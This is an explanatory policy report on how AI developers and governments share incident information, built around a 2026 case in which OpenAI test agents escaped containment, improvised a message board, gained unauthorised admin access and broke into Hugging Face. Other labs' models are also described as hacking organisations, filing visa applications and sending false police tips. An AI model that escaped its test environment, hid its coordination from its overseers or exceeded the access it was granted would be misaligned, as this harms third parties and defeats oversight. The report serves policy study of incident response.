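# Sharing AI incident information across borders between commercial rivals

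## What there is to share, and why partners hold it back

AI incident information covers how an AI system failed, or how someone misused, stole or tampered with it. The company that built the system usually has most of this information but rarely all of it. The victim of an intrusion has its own logs, a software supplier knows its own product, and a government may have intelligence that no company can see. By pooling what they know, companies and governments can fix a flaw before it harms the next user, or at least recognise the same problem when it reaches them. Sharing is difficult because those who need the information often compete with whoever has it, or answer to a different government.

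Computer security teams, airlines, nuclear operators and health authorities have shared accounts of failures for decades, and most proposals for AI borrow from at least one of these fields. Interest in an AI version rose in the summer of 2026. That July, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) being tested by the American developer OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could see the intrusion but not where it came from, and OpenAI did not recognise the evidence of its origin in its own records.

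### Incidents, near misses and other things worth telling

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. This is close to the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. The OECD counts harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the OECD's definition with several others.

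The Hugging Face break-in is an example, though people disagree about what kind of harm it was. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public monitor whose contents are not official OECD views, lists it as disruption of critical infrastructure. Analysts at OT-ISAC, a membership body for companies that run industrial equipment, told their members that nobody had confirmed any targeting of critical infrastructure. Both can be right, because the OECD entry counts a large AI platform as infrastructure, while the OT-ISAC analysts had industrial plant in mind. A government that had promised to share only infrastructure incidents would still have to decide whether this was one.

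A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office, according to an Associated Press chronology published by ABC News, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Specialists dispute whether near misses belong in the same register as real harms. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that could have caused harm as incidents, as do the editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection. The OECD does not, and most mandatory reporting laws set even narrower thresholds. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses as part of how they detect problems, and that AI has no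 widely adopted equivalent. This gap matters because a near miss can teach much the same lesson as an accident, with far less harm. Near misses are also the easiest events to keep quiet, because there is no victim to complain.

Misuse is the harmful use of a system that works as its makers built it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A criminal who released such a worm would be misusing those models. A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody could exploit, whether or not anybody has. OpenAI found several during 2026 in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. Model compromise is theft of a model, tampering with it or unauthorised access to it. An intruder who copied a developer's weights,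 the numbers that make up a trained model, would have compromised that model even if they never used the copy.

These kinds of event need different experts. In May 2026, staff at NIST, the US standards agency, planned to write one set of guidance for attacks on AI systems and another for misuse and malfunction (workshop slides, *AI Incident Response*). But identifying the kind of event can require facts that someone else has. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff did not know which model had powered the attack. They guessed that it was either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had broken or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Either would have pointed to misuse. The actual cause was a malfunction during a developer's test, and the evidence was in OpenAI's logs.

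Sidhu and colleagues argue that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, because the signs are scattered across cloud providers, downstream developers and users. They cite research on AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Most discussion of the subject conflates information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body whose member developers signed an agreement in March 2025 to share AI risk information, tried to distinguish them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety-relevant knowledge in several directions, meant to help participants learn before something happens. In incident reporting, a firm notifies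 an authority of a defined event within a set period, generally because a law or an agreement requires it, and the information goes one way. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. The affected developer's own technical, legal and security staff do most of that work, often in a hurry and with incomplete information.

The FMF wants to keep the three separate because a badly designed version of one can undermine another. If joining a sharing forum exposes a firm to reporting duties, the firm will tell the forum less. If a reporting deadline assumes a finished analysis of causes, regulators will receive guesses. Receiving reports does not give an office people who can act on them. The FMF would also leave most near misses to voluntary channels. Its members are the firms that a reporting law would bind, so its preference for narrow duties is unsurprising. But the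 distinction does not depend on that preference, and advocates of strict reporting laws need it just as much.

Information travels along four channels:

- **Firm to firm.** OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in Artifactory.
- **Firm to state.** Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement.
- **State to state.** Governments do much of this out of public view. According to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026), Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed in October 2026 that interested countries and other parties begin a more organised version.
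- **State to firm.** National security teams publish warnings that companies can act on.

Publication is a cruder alternative, which reaches everybody at once, attackers included. It mattered a good deal in the Hugging Face case.

Computer security already has institutions for these exchanges. A CERT or CSIRT is a team that receives reports of security incidents and coordinates the response, often for a whole country. Thailand's team, ThaiCERT, for instance, relayed Hugging Face's account of the break-in to its readers in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026).

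An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a membership body through which firms in one sector exchange threat information. After the break-in, analysts at OT-ISAC reconciled the two companies' public accounts, noted that nobody had independently validated all the technical details, and assessed the implications for members' equipment.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means privately telling a product's maker about a flaw and delaying publication until a fix is ready. This gives the maker time to write the fix before attackers learn about the flaw.

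### Who learned what about the Hugging Face break-in

Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, so the history of what its staff knew relies largely on the company's own account.

Around 26 May an internal OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a test of hacking ability, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents overloaded OpenAI's copy of Artifactory and caused an outage, which prompted an internal investigation. OpenAI later described the outage and investigation at a security conference, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). On 5 July the investigators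 found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, told JFrog about the vulnerability on 6 July, and resumed its cyber tests the next day.

By then at least two groups inside the company had seen part of the pattern, but the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not understand that the agents had improvised a message board, or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

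Every scheme for outside sharing faces this difficulty. A duty to warn rivals or governments would have achieved little in early July, because the people responsible for the warning did not yet understand the information they had. JFrog received news of a flaw in a product, but OpenAI's chronology records no wider warning at that date about how its agents were behaving, which is what other developers could have used.

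Between 8 and 13 July, agents left the test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack logs, which held more than 17,000 events, with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the material. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, so the analysis also sent no attacker data or stolen credentials outside the company. On 16 July Hugging Face published what it knew, describing an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. It advised users to replace their access tokens and said it had informed law enforcement.

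OpenAI learned of the break-in from that announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July a new internal alert pointed to strange behaviour in a test, but still nobody connected the test behaviour to the break-in.

The connection became clear on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own clean-up. It also reported that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

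OpenAI learned from the announcement of 16 July that a break-in had happened, but for four days that was not enough to make the match. The two companies made it by comparing technical details that neither had published. They might have made it sooner if Hugging Face had recognised the server name and contacted OpenAI itself, though it is unclear from OpenAI's account when Hugging Face first saw that name.

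OpenAI told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement. Arnold and Llerena (2026) start from this gap in arguing for stronger disclosure duties in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. ThaiCERT's notice, also dated 21 July, passed on the earlier account and so was outdated almost as soon as it appeared.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) did not name the vendor of the flawed software, with which it was still working on a fix. In an update on 28 July, it identified the software as Artifactory and disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, whose owners it was contacting directly. One of the companies concerned appears in the August report only as "Organization 1".

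What the authorities knew is harder to establish. Hugging Face did not say which agencies it had informed. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*, a security vendor's blog post, relays a Reuters account that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI recognised its own agent. This account is second-hand, but it fits OpenAI's dates. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities. By 23 July the White House was following the matter, according to Revell's (2026) *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, a news story on the congressman's website, reports an official's statement that the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure.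 That disclosure was already public, so the briefing falls well short of a notification.

OpenAI may not have owed the authorities anything more. Arnold and Llerena of the legal research institute LawAI thought it far from clear that existing state incident-reporting laws covered the break-in. Analysts at the think tank IAPS thought it probably fell below the reporting thresholds, and concluded in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that policymakers would learn only what the companies volunteered. They wanted Congress to ask OpenAI, among other things, when and how it had notified Hugging Face and what internal rules it had for informing affected parties. The August report answered the question about timing, but only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

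OpenAI also invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. They published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The researchers had access to over a thousand unredacted transcripts, which Redwood Research praised as a precedent for independent investigation. They reported that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

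This is far more access than a company normally gives outsiders, but OpenAI chose which days the researchers would examine, and the period ended on 13 July. The signs in May and the discovery on 19 and 20 July fell outside it, so readers still have only the company's account of them. Transluce's finding about the Education Department had a different origin. Transluce announced it on the day that OpenAI reported some unexpected but apparently harmless contact between its agents and other US government websites, adding an attempted attack to OpenAI's own list.

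Meanwhile, other developers had begun reviewing their own records, and similar events came to light that, according to Matias and Zhang, firms had not previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*.

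The same contractor, the security firm Irregular, ran the tests in both the Meta and Google cases. Its spokesperson said that the Meta episode involved a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The competitors shared a supplier, and at least two of the cases involved the same fault, but each company disclosed its case separately. The Associated Press chronology does not establish when Google first knew. If Google knew in May, it could have warned its rivals privately about two months before the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI's on-call staff might have read the June alert differently. This is speculation, but supporters of sharing have this sort of benefit in mind.

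In a cross-border case from the same chronology, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health-spending statistics on 18 June but reached no personal information. Australians learned of it when their prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed it after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. At a closed-door meeting in October, officials from several countries asked OpenAI and Anthropic for greater transparency and faster reports, according to Ng (2026), in *Singapore International Cyber Week*. Singapore's national security minister, K Shanmugam, confirmed the approach to the firms in AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026).

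### The price of speaking and the price of silence

Partners can hold back incident information without acting in bad faith. Everyone who had some of it stood to lose something by sharing it, and usually by withholding it too.

| Who has the facts | Possible losses from speaking | Possible losses from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer whose system failed | Trade secrets about unreleased models and methods; reputation; lawsuits; regulatory action | Trust, if somebody else reveals the event; the victim's help in finding the cause; the chance to prevent a repeat |
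| Organisation that suffered the harm | Customers; clues to its defences; claims from users | Users' chance to protect themselves; facts that only the source of the harm has |
| Supplier of flawed software | Sales; attacks on customers who have not yet installed a fix | Heavier damage to customers once attackers find the flaw unaided |
| Rival developer with a similar event | The appearance of being safer than its competitors; freedom from the same lawsuits and inquiries | Other firms' willingness to warn it next time |
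| Government | Intelligence sources; a partner's confidence; embarrassment over its own systems | Protection of its own companies and its allies; warnings in return |

Trade secrets are a larger obstacle in AI than the term suggests, because explaining a failure often means revealing research. OpenAI could not explain the break-in without revealing that it had an internal prototype more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. A competitor would have wanted to know about the prototype in June.

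Sharing also carried a real legal risk. The FMF says that fear of regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability destroys the value of sharing. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the same week that the company published its fullest account of the break-in. The break-in had already been public for a month, so the account may not have prompted the subpoena. OpenAI's outside forensic experts worked for its lawyers, an arrangement that American companies often choose because legal privilege may then protect the findings.

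The most legitimate reason to delay sharing details of an incident is that they could help attackers, but this applies only until customers have installed a fix. OpenAI had a sound case for not naming Artifactory while JFrog worked on a fix. Companies may also withhold details out of embarrassment, which has no such time limit. A company that still cites security long after a repair probably has some other reason.

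Staying silent can also harm a company, as Google found when a newspaper asked first and OpenAI found in Australia. But a company that discloses an incident suffers the harm immediately and alone. Silence mostly harms others, such as the next victim or the next developer to hire the same contractor, and it harms the silent company only if the facts come out. A company can therefore do best by free riding, which means listening to everyone and telling no one, but if enough companies do this, no information gets shared. Arnold and Llerena cite the same reluctance when they argue for compulsory reports. They say companies understand the technology far better than governments do and may not volunteer the events that would narrow the gap.

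The main proposals differ over who should hear about incidents first. The FMF would start with competing developers sharing voluntarily in a closed group, and bring in governments later. Those who share Arnold and Llerena's view would require developers to report serious events to governments, which could then inform one another. Others would send confidential reports to a neutral international body. The international reporting pilot that Wong proposed on 28 October comes close to this (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Some care most about which states take part. One camp would share only with close allies, while another would include rivals. The второй camp sees room for the kind of agreement that Singapore's Tan Kiat How described to a forum on China in September, when he said that countries with different rules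 could find common ground on incident reporting (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026).

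## Let competing firms share in a closed group first

Supporters of a closed group argue that AI developers understand incident information best. When an agent misbehaves during a test, its developer has the logs, the model and the engineers who can interpret them. The people who could use an explanation soonest mostly work for competitors, which are building similar systems that may have the same flaw. A government office that received the logs would often have to ask a developer what they meant.

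Supporters also expect companies to be franker in small groups. In a forum of six, each company knows who will read its message, notices when another member only listens, and can stop talking to a member that misuses what it hears. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) considers sharing heavily dependent on trust because participants contribute in the expectation of receiving something back. Supporters share the FMF's worry that members will say less in a forum that can trigger reporting duties.

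Speed is another argument for starting with a closed group. Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that building on trusted relationships would work faster and better than starting new institutions. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he noted that many developers already had voluntary channels to the US government, including one to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Companies could therefore share within a closed group first and still inform governments. Supporters of this approach want the companies' own channel to work well before anyone attaches duties to it.

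### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the FMF in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its founding mandate was to set up secure ways for companies, governments and other interested parties to share information about AI risks, and it began with its member companies. The FMF spent about a year working with members' lawyers and technical experts on the scope and legal protections of an information-sharing agreement. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published on 28 March 2025, reported that all members had signed it.

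By then the FMF had already tried the more modest step of briefing members on material that one of them was publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), the FMF helped notify researchers at the other firms. It did the same when OpenAI published reports on people who misuse its models.

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

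- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** in a model. Jailbreaks belong here, and so does data poisoning, in which somebody plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- **Threats** to a model, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to it or to manipulate it. Members can share details of the attackers and their methods.
- **Capabilities of concern**, which could cause harm on a large scale. The FMF's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and a model's ability to act autonomously.

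These categories describe models and attackers rather than events. A developer could report an agent's escape from a test as a capability of concern, since the list includes hacking and autonomy. But it has no obvious place for a badly configured test environment or an alert that staff misread, which were much of what other developers needed to hear about the break-ins of 2026.

A recipient may use the information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum lets members use it for nine purposes: to detect threats, monitor their systems for misuse, find and fix their own vulnerabilities, prepare for incidents, design evaluations, strengthen safeguards, conduct safety research, write internal safety policies, and train their models to close known safety gaps.

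An engineer can easily follow such a rule when the information is a list of suspicious accounts, because the list does not help in building a better model. The rule is harder to follow when a rival explains how its agent came to do something new, because the engineer will still remember the explanation when they return to product work. The FMF's published descriptions do not cover who checks compliance or what happens to a member that breaks the rule.

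They are almost as brief about the supporting arrangements. The FMF says its legal and technical systems allow confidential exchange while protecting intellectual property and keeping members within antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell one another. Yet fourteen months after the signing, Meserole asked Congress on the FMF's behalf for clearer guidance on what firms may share under antitrust and export-control law. He also wanted to know when information that a firm volunteers to an agency might become public.

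In its February 2026 *Progress Update* on the first year, the FMF reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The FMF had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that both a researcher and an attacker might ask. By May it credited the shared information with concrete improvements in safety and security across the member firms.

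This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. The FMF's accounts do not include the text of the agreement, the number of items shared, the usual delay between discovery and sharing, or the number of members that contributed. They also give no example of a member fixing a flaw because another member had warned it. There are good reasons to keep the details secret, but a yearly total and a typical delay would reveal nothing about any member's model. Without even those figures, the first-year results are weak evidence.

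The events of 2026 are a tougher test of the agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose models all broke into other organisations' systems, are all FMF members, and the agreement was more than a year old when the Hugging Face break-in happened. The public accounts of these cases mention no warning through the FMF, but the channel is confidential, so there may have been one. Supporters can also fairly reply that a company cannot share what it has not recognised, and OpenAI did not connect its own evidence until 20 July. Still, Anthropic and Meta both ran into the same problem with a test environment, and a private channel between rivals should be good at catching that kind of shared problem.

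### Sharing about copied models

The best-documented use of the channel since then concerns distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this legitimately, for example to make a smaller version of their own model. American developers object when a competitor distills their models on a large scale and against their terms of service. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that Anthropic had published the most detailed report of such copying. In it, Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions with its models.

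The FMF issued a brief on "adversarial distillation" on 23 February 2026, according to its list of *Publications*. Six weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect attempts at adversarial distillation.

Rivals have a clear reason to cooperate on this. A copier whose accounts one developer has closed can open new ones with another, so each developer benefits from knowing what the others have spotted. The victim also has little to lose by reporting the attack, because it has done nothing wrong and can describe suspicious accounts without explaining how its model works.

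Meserole treats distillation as a danger to the public because the copied model can acquire the original's capabilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the model openly, anyone can misuse it. This safety concern is real, but the three companies also have a commercial interest in stopping cheaper competitors. Catching a copier serves both safety and that commercial interest, so a rule that limits members to "safety and security" uses does little to separate the two.

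In November 2026 the FMF turned to jailbreaks that help attackers hack. Its staff and members had no common way to rate their severity, so two companies might rate the same jailbreak differently, or fix a minor one before a dangerous one. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out a scale with four components: how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared the scale to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws.

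A shared scale makes a warning from a rival more useful, because the recipient can tell how urgently to act. It also helps companies outside the FMF, since anyone can read the framework and comment on it until 21 December. The FMF has not yet established whether different assessors would give the same jailbreak similar scores.

### What banks and hospitals learned from ISACs

The main precedent for a closed industry group is the ISAC, a sector's own information sharing centre. The idea goes back to 1998, when a directive from President Bill Clinton encouraged the industries that run American infrastructure to set up such centres. Banks and other financial firms started theirs, FS-ISAC, in 1999. The National Council of ISACs, through which the centres exchange information, followed in 2003, according to Health-ISAC's *ISAC chief on CISA security rollbacks*.

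A company that joins its sector's centre accepts the centre's confidentiality rules. If a member bank receives a convincing fake invoice that carries malicious software, it sends the centre details such as the sender's address and a digital fingerprint of the file. It can usually ask the centre to leave out its name. Analysts compare the submission with others and with government warnings, judge how serious the threat is, and send members an alert with advice on what to block. Members also talk directly to each other. For example, IT-ISAC, the technology industry's centre, runs a technical committee and special interest groups, including forums on AI-related threats.

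Anonymity helps a nervous member to submit something, but it can also make a group share less. At a security conference, Denise Anderson, who heads the health sector's centre, recalled that banks in FS-ISAC's early days were reluctant to put their names to what they shared, and that this discouraged others. She said members shared more when they could see who was sharing (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Six AI developers could hardly stay anonymous anyway, because a description of the model that failed would usually identify its maker.

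Anderson also told the conference about a 2012 attack in which hackers linked to Iran flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic. They knocked out a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it had the same name as one of their targets. Members of FS-ISAC sent staff to help it reopen. A well-established group can give a small company this kind of help, but only if somebody in the group cares about small companies.

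FS-ISAC admits financial firms from many countries, so a bank in one country can warn a bank in another about an attack without going through either government. In 2017 it opened a regional analysis centre in Singapore with the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator. The following year it started a forum for central banks and supervisors, separate from the one banks use. National laws may still require a bank that shares a warning to report the attack to its own supervisor. Advocates of a closed AI group want much the same arrangement.

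But banks use ISACs mostly to discuss outsiders who attack them. A bank that reports a fake invoice isn't admitting a failure or helping other banks win its customers. Distillation and jailbreaks are similar enough to these attacks that the ISAC record is encouraging. It is much less informative about whether a developer will tell its rivals that its own agent escaped, that its staff ignored an alert, or that an unreleased model is more capable than anyone thought.

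### Plans for an AI centre and a standards body

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan asked the Department of Homeland Security to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Cyber Director's office to establish an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. AI companies would use it to exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then alert hospitals, utilities and others.

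In February the plan was still a draft memo circulating among agencies, and Nick Andersen of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said there was no timeline. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he wanted a design good enough that the industry would not later feel the need for "a separate, parallel group". He also wanted to avoid duplicating groups that companies already ran, as Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported from the same event. No launch seems to have followed. Industries can set up their own centres without the government, as telecom firms did in May 2026.

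On 14 July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. President Donald Trump had ordered its creation in June, in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which calls for voluntary collaboration between government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Gold Eagle deals mainly with the flaws that AI systems find in other people's software. It would offer little help to an AI developer whose agent had escaped, beyond a way to report any software flaw the agent had exploited.

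Gold Eagle has a wider membership than the FMF, since it includes developers of open-source models, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

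CISA's own position has since become less certain. In August, a report covered in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) urged the government to put CISA in charge of protecting AI as a sector of critical infrastructure. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was absent from public discussions of the president's new AI task force, and that experts thought the group might struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. Business groups were also still pressing Congress for a ten-year renewal of the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). A new AI centre would therefore start with both CISA's role and the law's long-term future unsettled.

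IT-ISAC thinks the government should not build a separate ISAC for AI. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, it argued that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing has no ISAC of its own. Existing centres look at all the threats to their members together. They know how an attack on a hospital differs from an attack on a bank, and they have established ways to exchange sensitive information with the government. Officials can already share any intelligence they have about AI-driven attacks.

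IT-ISAC has a stake in the answer, but the argument is convincing for attacks that use AI. A hospital facing an AI-written phishing campaign needs advice on phishing from people who understand hospitals. The argument is weaker for failures of AI systems themselves. If a widely used model starts leaking patients' records, the hospitals' ISAC can collect the complaints, but only the developer can find the cause, and other developers need to know whether their models do the same. Existing ISACs could pass such warnings to the businesses that use AI, but they would still need a reliable source of facts among developers.

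Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also reportedly plan to launch their own body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed the plan from a report by The Information, which cited people familiar with it. The body would reportedly certify outside auditors and set standards for how developers test models before release and how they report safety incidents.

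It would deal with incidents, at least by writing rules for reporting them. It is unclear from the reports whether it would also receive incident reports, investigate them or warn other companies, which are very different jobs. A rule that members must report serious incidents within three days would change little if the office receiving the reports could not demand missing facts.

The three companies modelled the plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and it answers to a federal regulator. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order to provide it failed to win enough support within the administration. They now plan to go ahead without it. Nobody has set out what enforcement powers the new body would have, so for now the comparison with FINRA is mostly an aspiration.

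### The people outside the room

The Hugging Face break-in shows the drawback of a closed group most clearly. Neither Hugging Face nor JFrog belongs to the FMF, yet Hugging Face had the server name that eventually helped OpenAI identify its own agents. If Hugging Face had been able to ask all the large developers in confidence whether anyone recognised the server, they might have identified the agents within hours of its announcement. A forum limited to developers cannot make this kind of match when the victim holds half of the evidence.

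Smaller developers also miss the warnings, as do some companies that release open-weight models, although Meta, which has released many, is a member. An attacker who finds the leading models well defended can switch to a model whose developer never received the warning. Membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards either. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI reported that testers had broken the safeguards of two of four leading models for under $300 each, and one of the two came from Google, which is a member.

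Chinese developers are the hardest case, because the FMF's members are using the channel to catch some of them copying models. A company that suspects DeepSeek of this is unlikely to send it a list of new jailbreaks, and export-control law might forbid some of the exchange anyway. DeepSeek might not do much with the list either. *Security Stress Test* (FAR.AI, 2026) found that a publicly known jailbreak for one DeepSeek model still worked, unchanged, on the model's successor. Admission to a sharing group would not have fixed that, because the jailbreak was already public. But a developer that wants to fix such flaws can act only on those it hears about, and the members keep the most dangerous ones among themselves.

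The public and businesses that deploy AI depend on what the members decide to release. A hospital that uses a model from an FMF member cannot know that the members are discussing a flaw in it.

The FMF has answers to much of this. It argues that a narrow group brings together the teams building the fixes, while a broad one would overload them with information of little value. ISACs face the same difficulty. At the conference where Anderson spoke, her counterpart from the retail industry's centre worried that automated alerts would become noise and that members would lose trust in the centres as a result. The FMF also publishes guidance that anyone can use, and it wants to develop tools for the wider industry that are too sensitive to publish. When a jailbreak has no fix yet, keeping it within a small group protects the public as well as the members.

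These are good reasons to limit who receives the details of an unfixed flaw. They are weaker reasons to exclude a company that has been attacked, or to withhold a short notice that a problem exists and a fix is coming. The FMF could admit victims during an investigation without giving them access to its archive of jailbreaks.

The FMF describes the present membership as a first step but has published no date for the next one. In February 2026 it intended to try sharing with companies outside the FMF, starting with other developers of advanced models. In May it was still working on that expansion and exploring what it might share with governments. Its founders had given it the task of including governments nearly three years earlier.

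## Require reports to governments, which then inform each other

Supporters of mandatory reporting doubt that developers will open their closed group to others, or admit their own failures within it, unless the law requires it. They want every developer of advanced AI to report serious incidents to a government by a fixed deadline, with penalties for those that fail to report. Governments would then warn one another, as computer security teams in different countries have done since around 1990.

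The best evidence for requiring reports is probably what happened in Australia. According to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had entered the country's health statistics portal, but waited a month to tell the Australian government and then emailed a general public inbox. The company has since apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its internal investigation first. Before the incident, OpenAI had said in a survey response, printed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), that it was already improving its protocols for AI safety incidents. A legal duty would at least have specified where to send the report and by when.

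OpenAI was far more open about the Hugging Face break-in, but that incident was already public. Google confirmed its three cases only when a newspaper asked. Governments most need to hear about incidents that are not already public, which companies seem less willing to explain.

Anthropic is a partial exception. In October 2026 it told the US government that a model under test had found a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It also disclosed that a model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, and a reporting deadline cannot shorten the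 time before detection.

Selective disclosure also makes incident records unreliable. Wei and Heim list evaluating safeguards and pricing insurance among the uses of incident reports, and both need a nearly complete count of incidents. If only willing companies report, a careful developer can look more dangerous than a silent one. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the California Legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and concluded that the state needed mandatory, standardised reports. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing advanced AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research.

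Governments can also pass on a warning without naming its source. Suppose a developer reports that AI agents it was testing reached the internet through a program for storing software packages. Officials could remove the company's name and model details, then tell a partner government which program to check and what to look for. A hospital or a small developer abroad could act on the warning without knowing which company was involved. A rival might still guess the source, because so few companies build such models. But the government could reach many organisations that don't belong to any developers' group.

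### The laws and their recipients

Two laws already require developers to report, and two more soon will. The European Union's *AI Act* covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Public Act 0538* take effect at the start of 2027.

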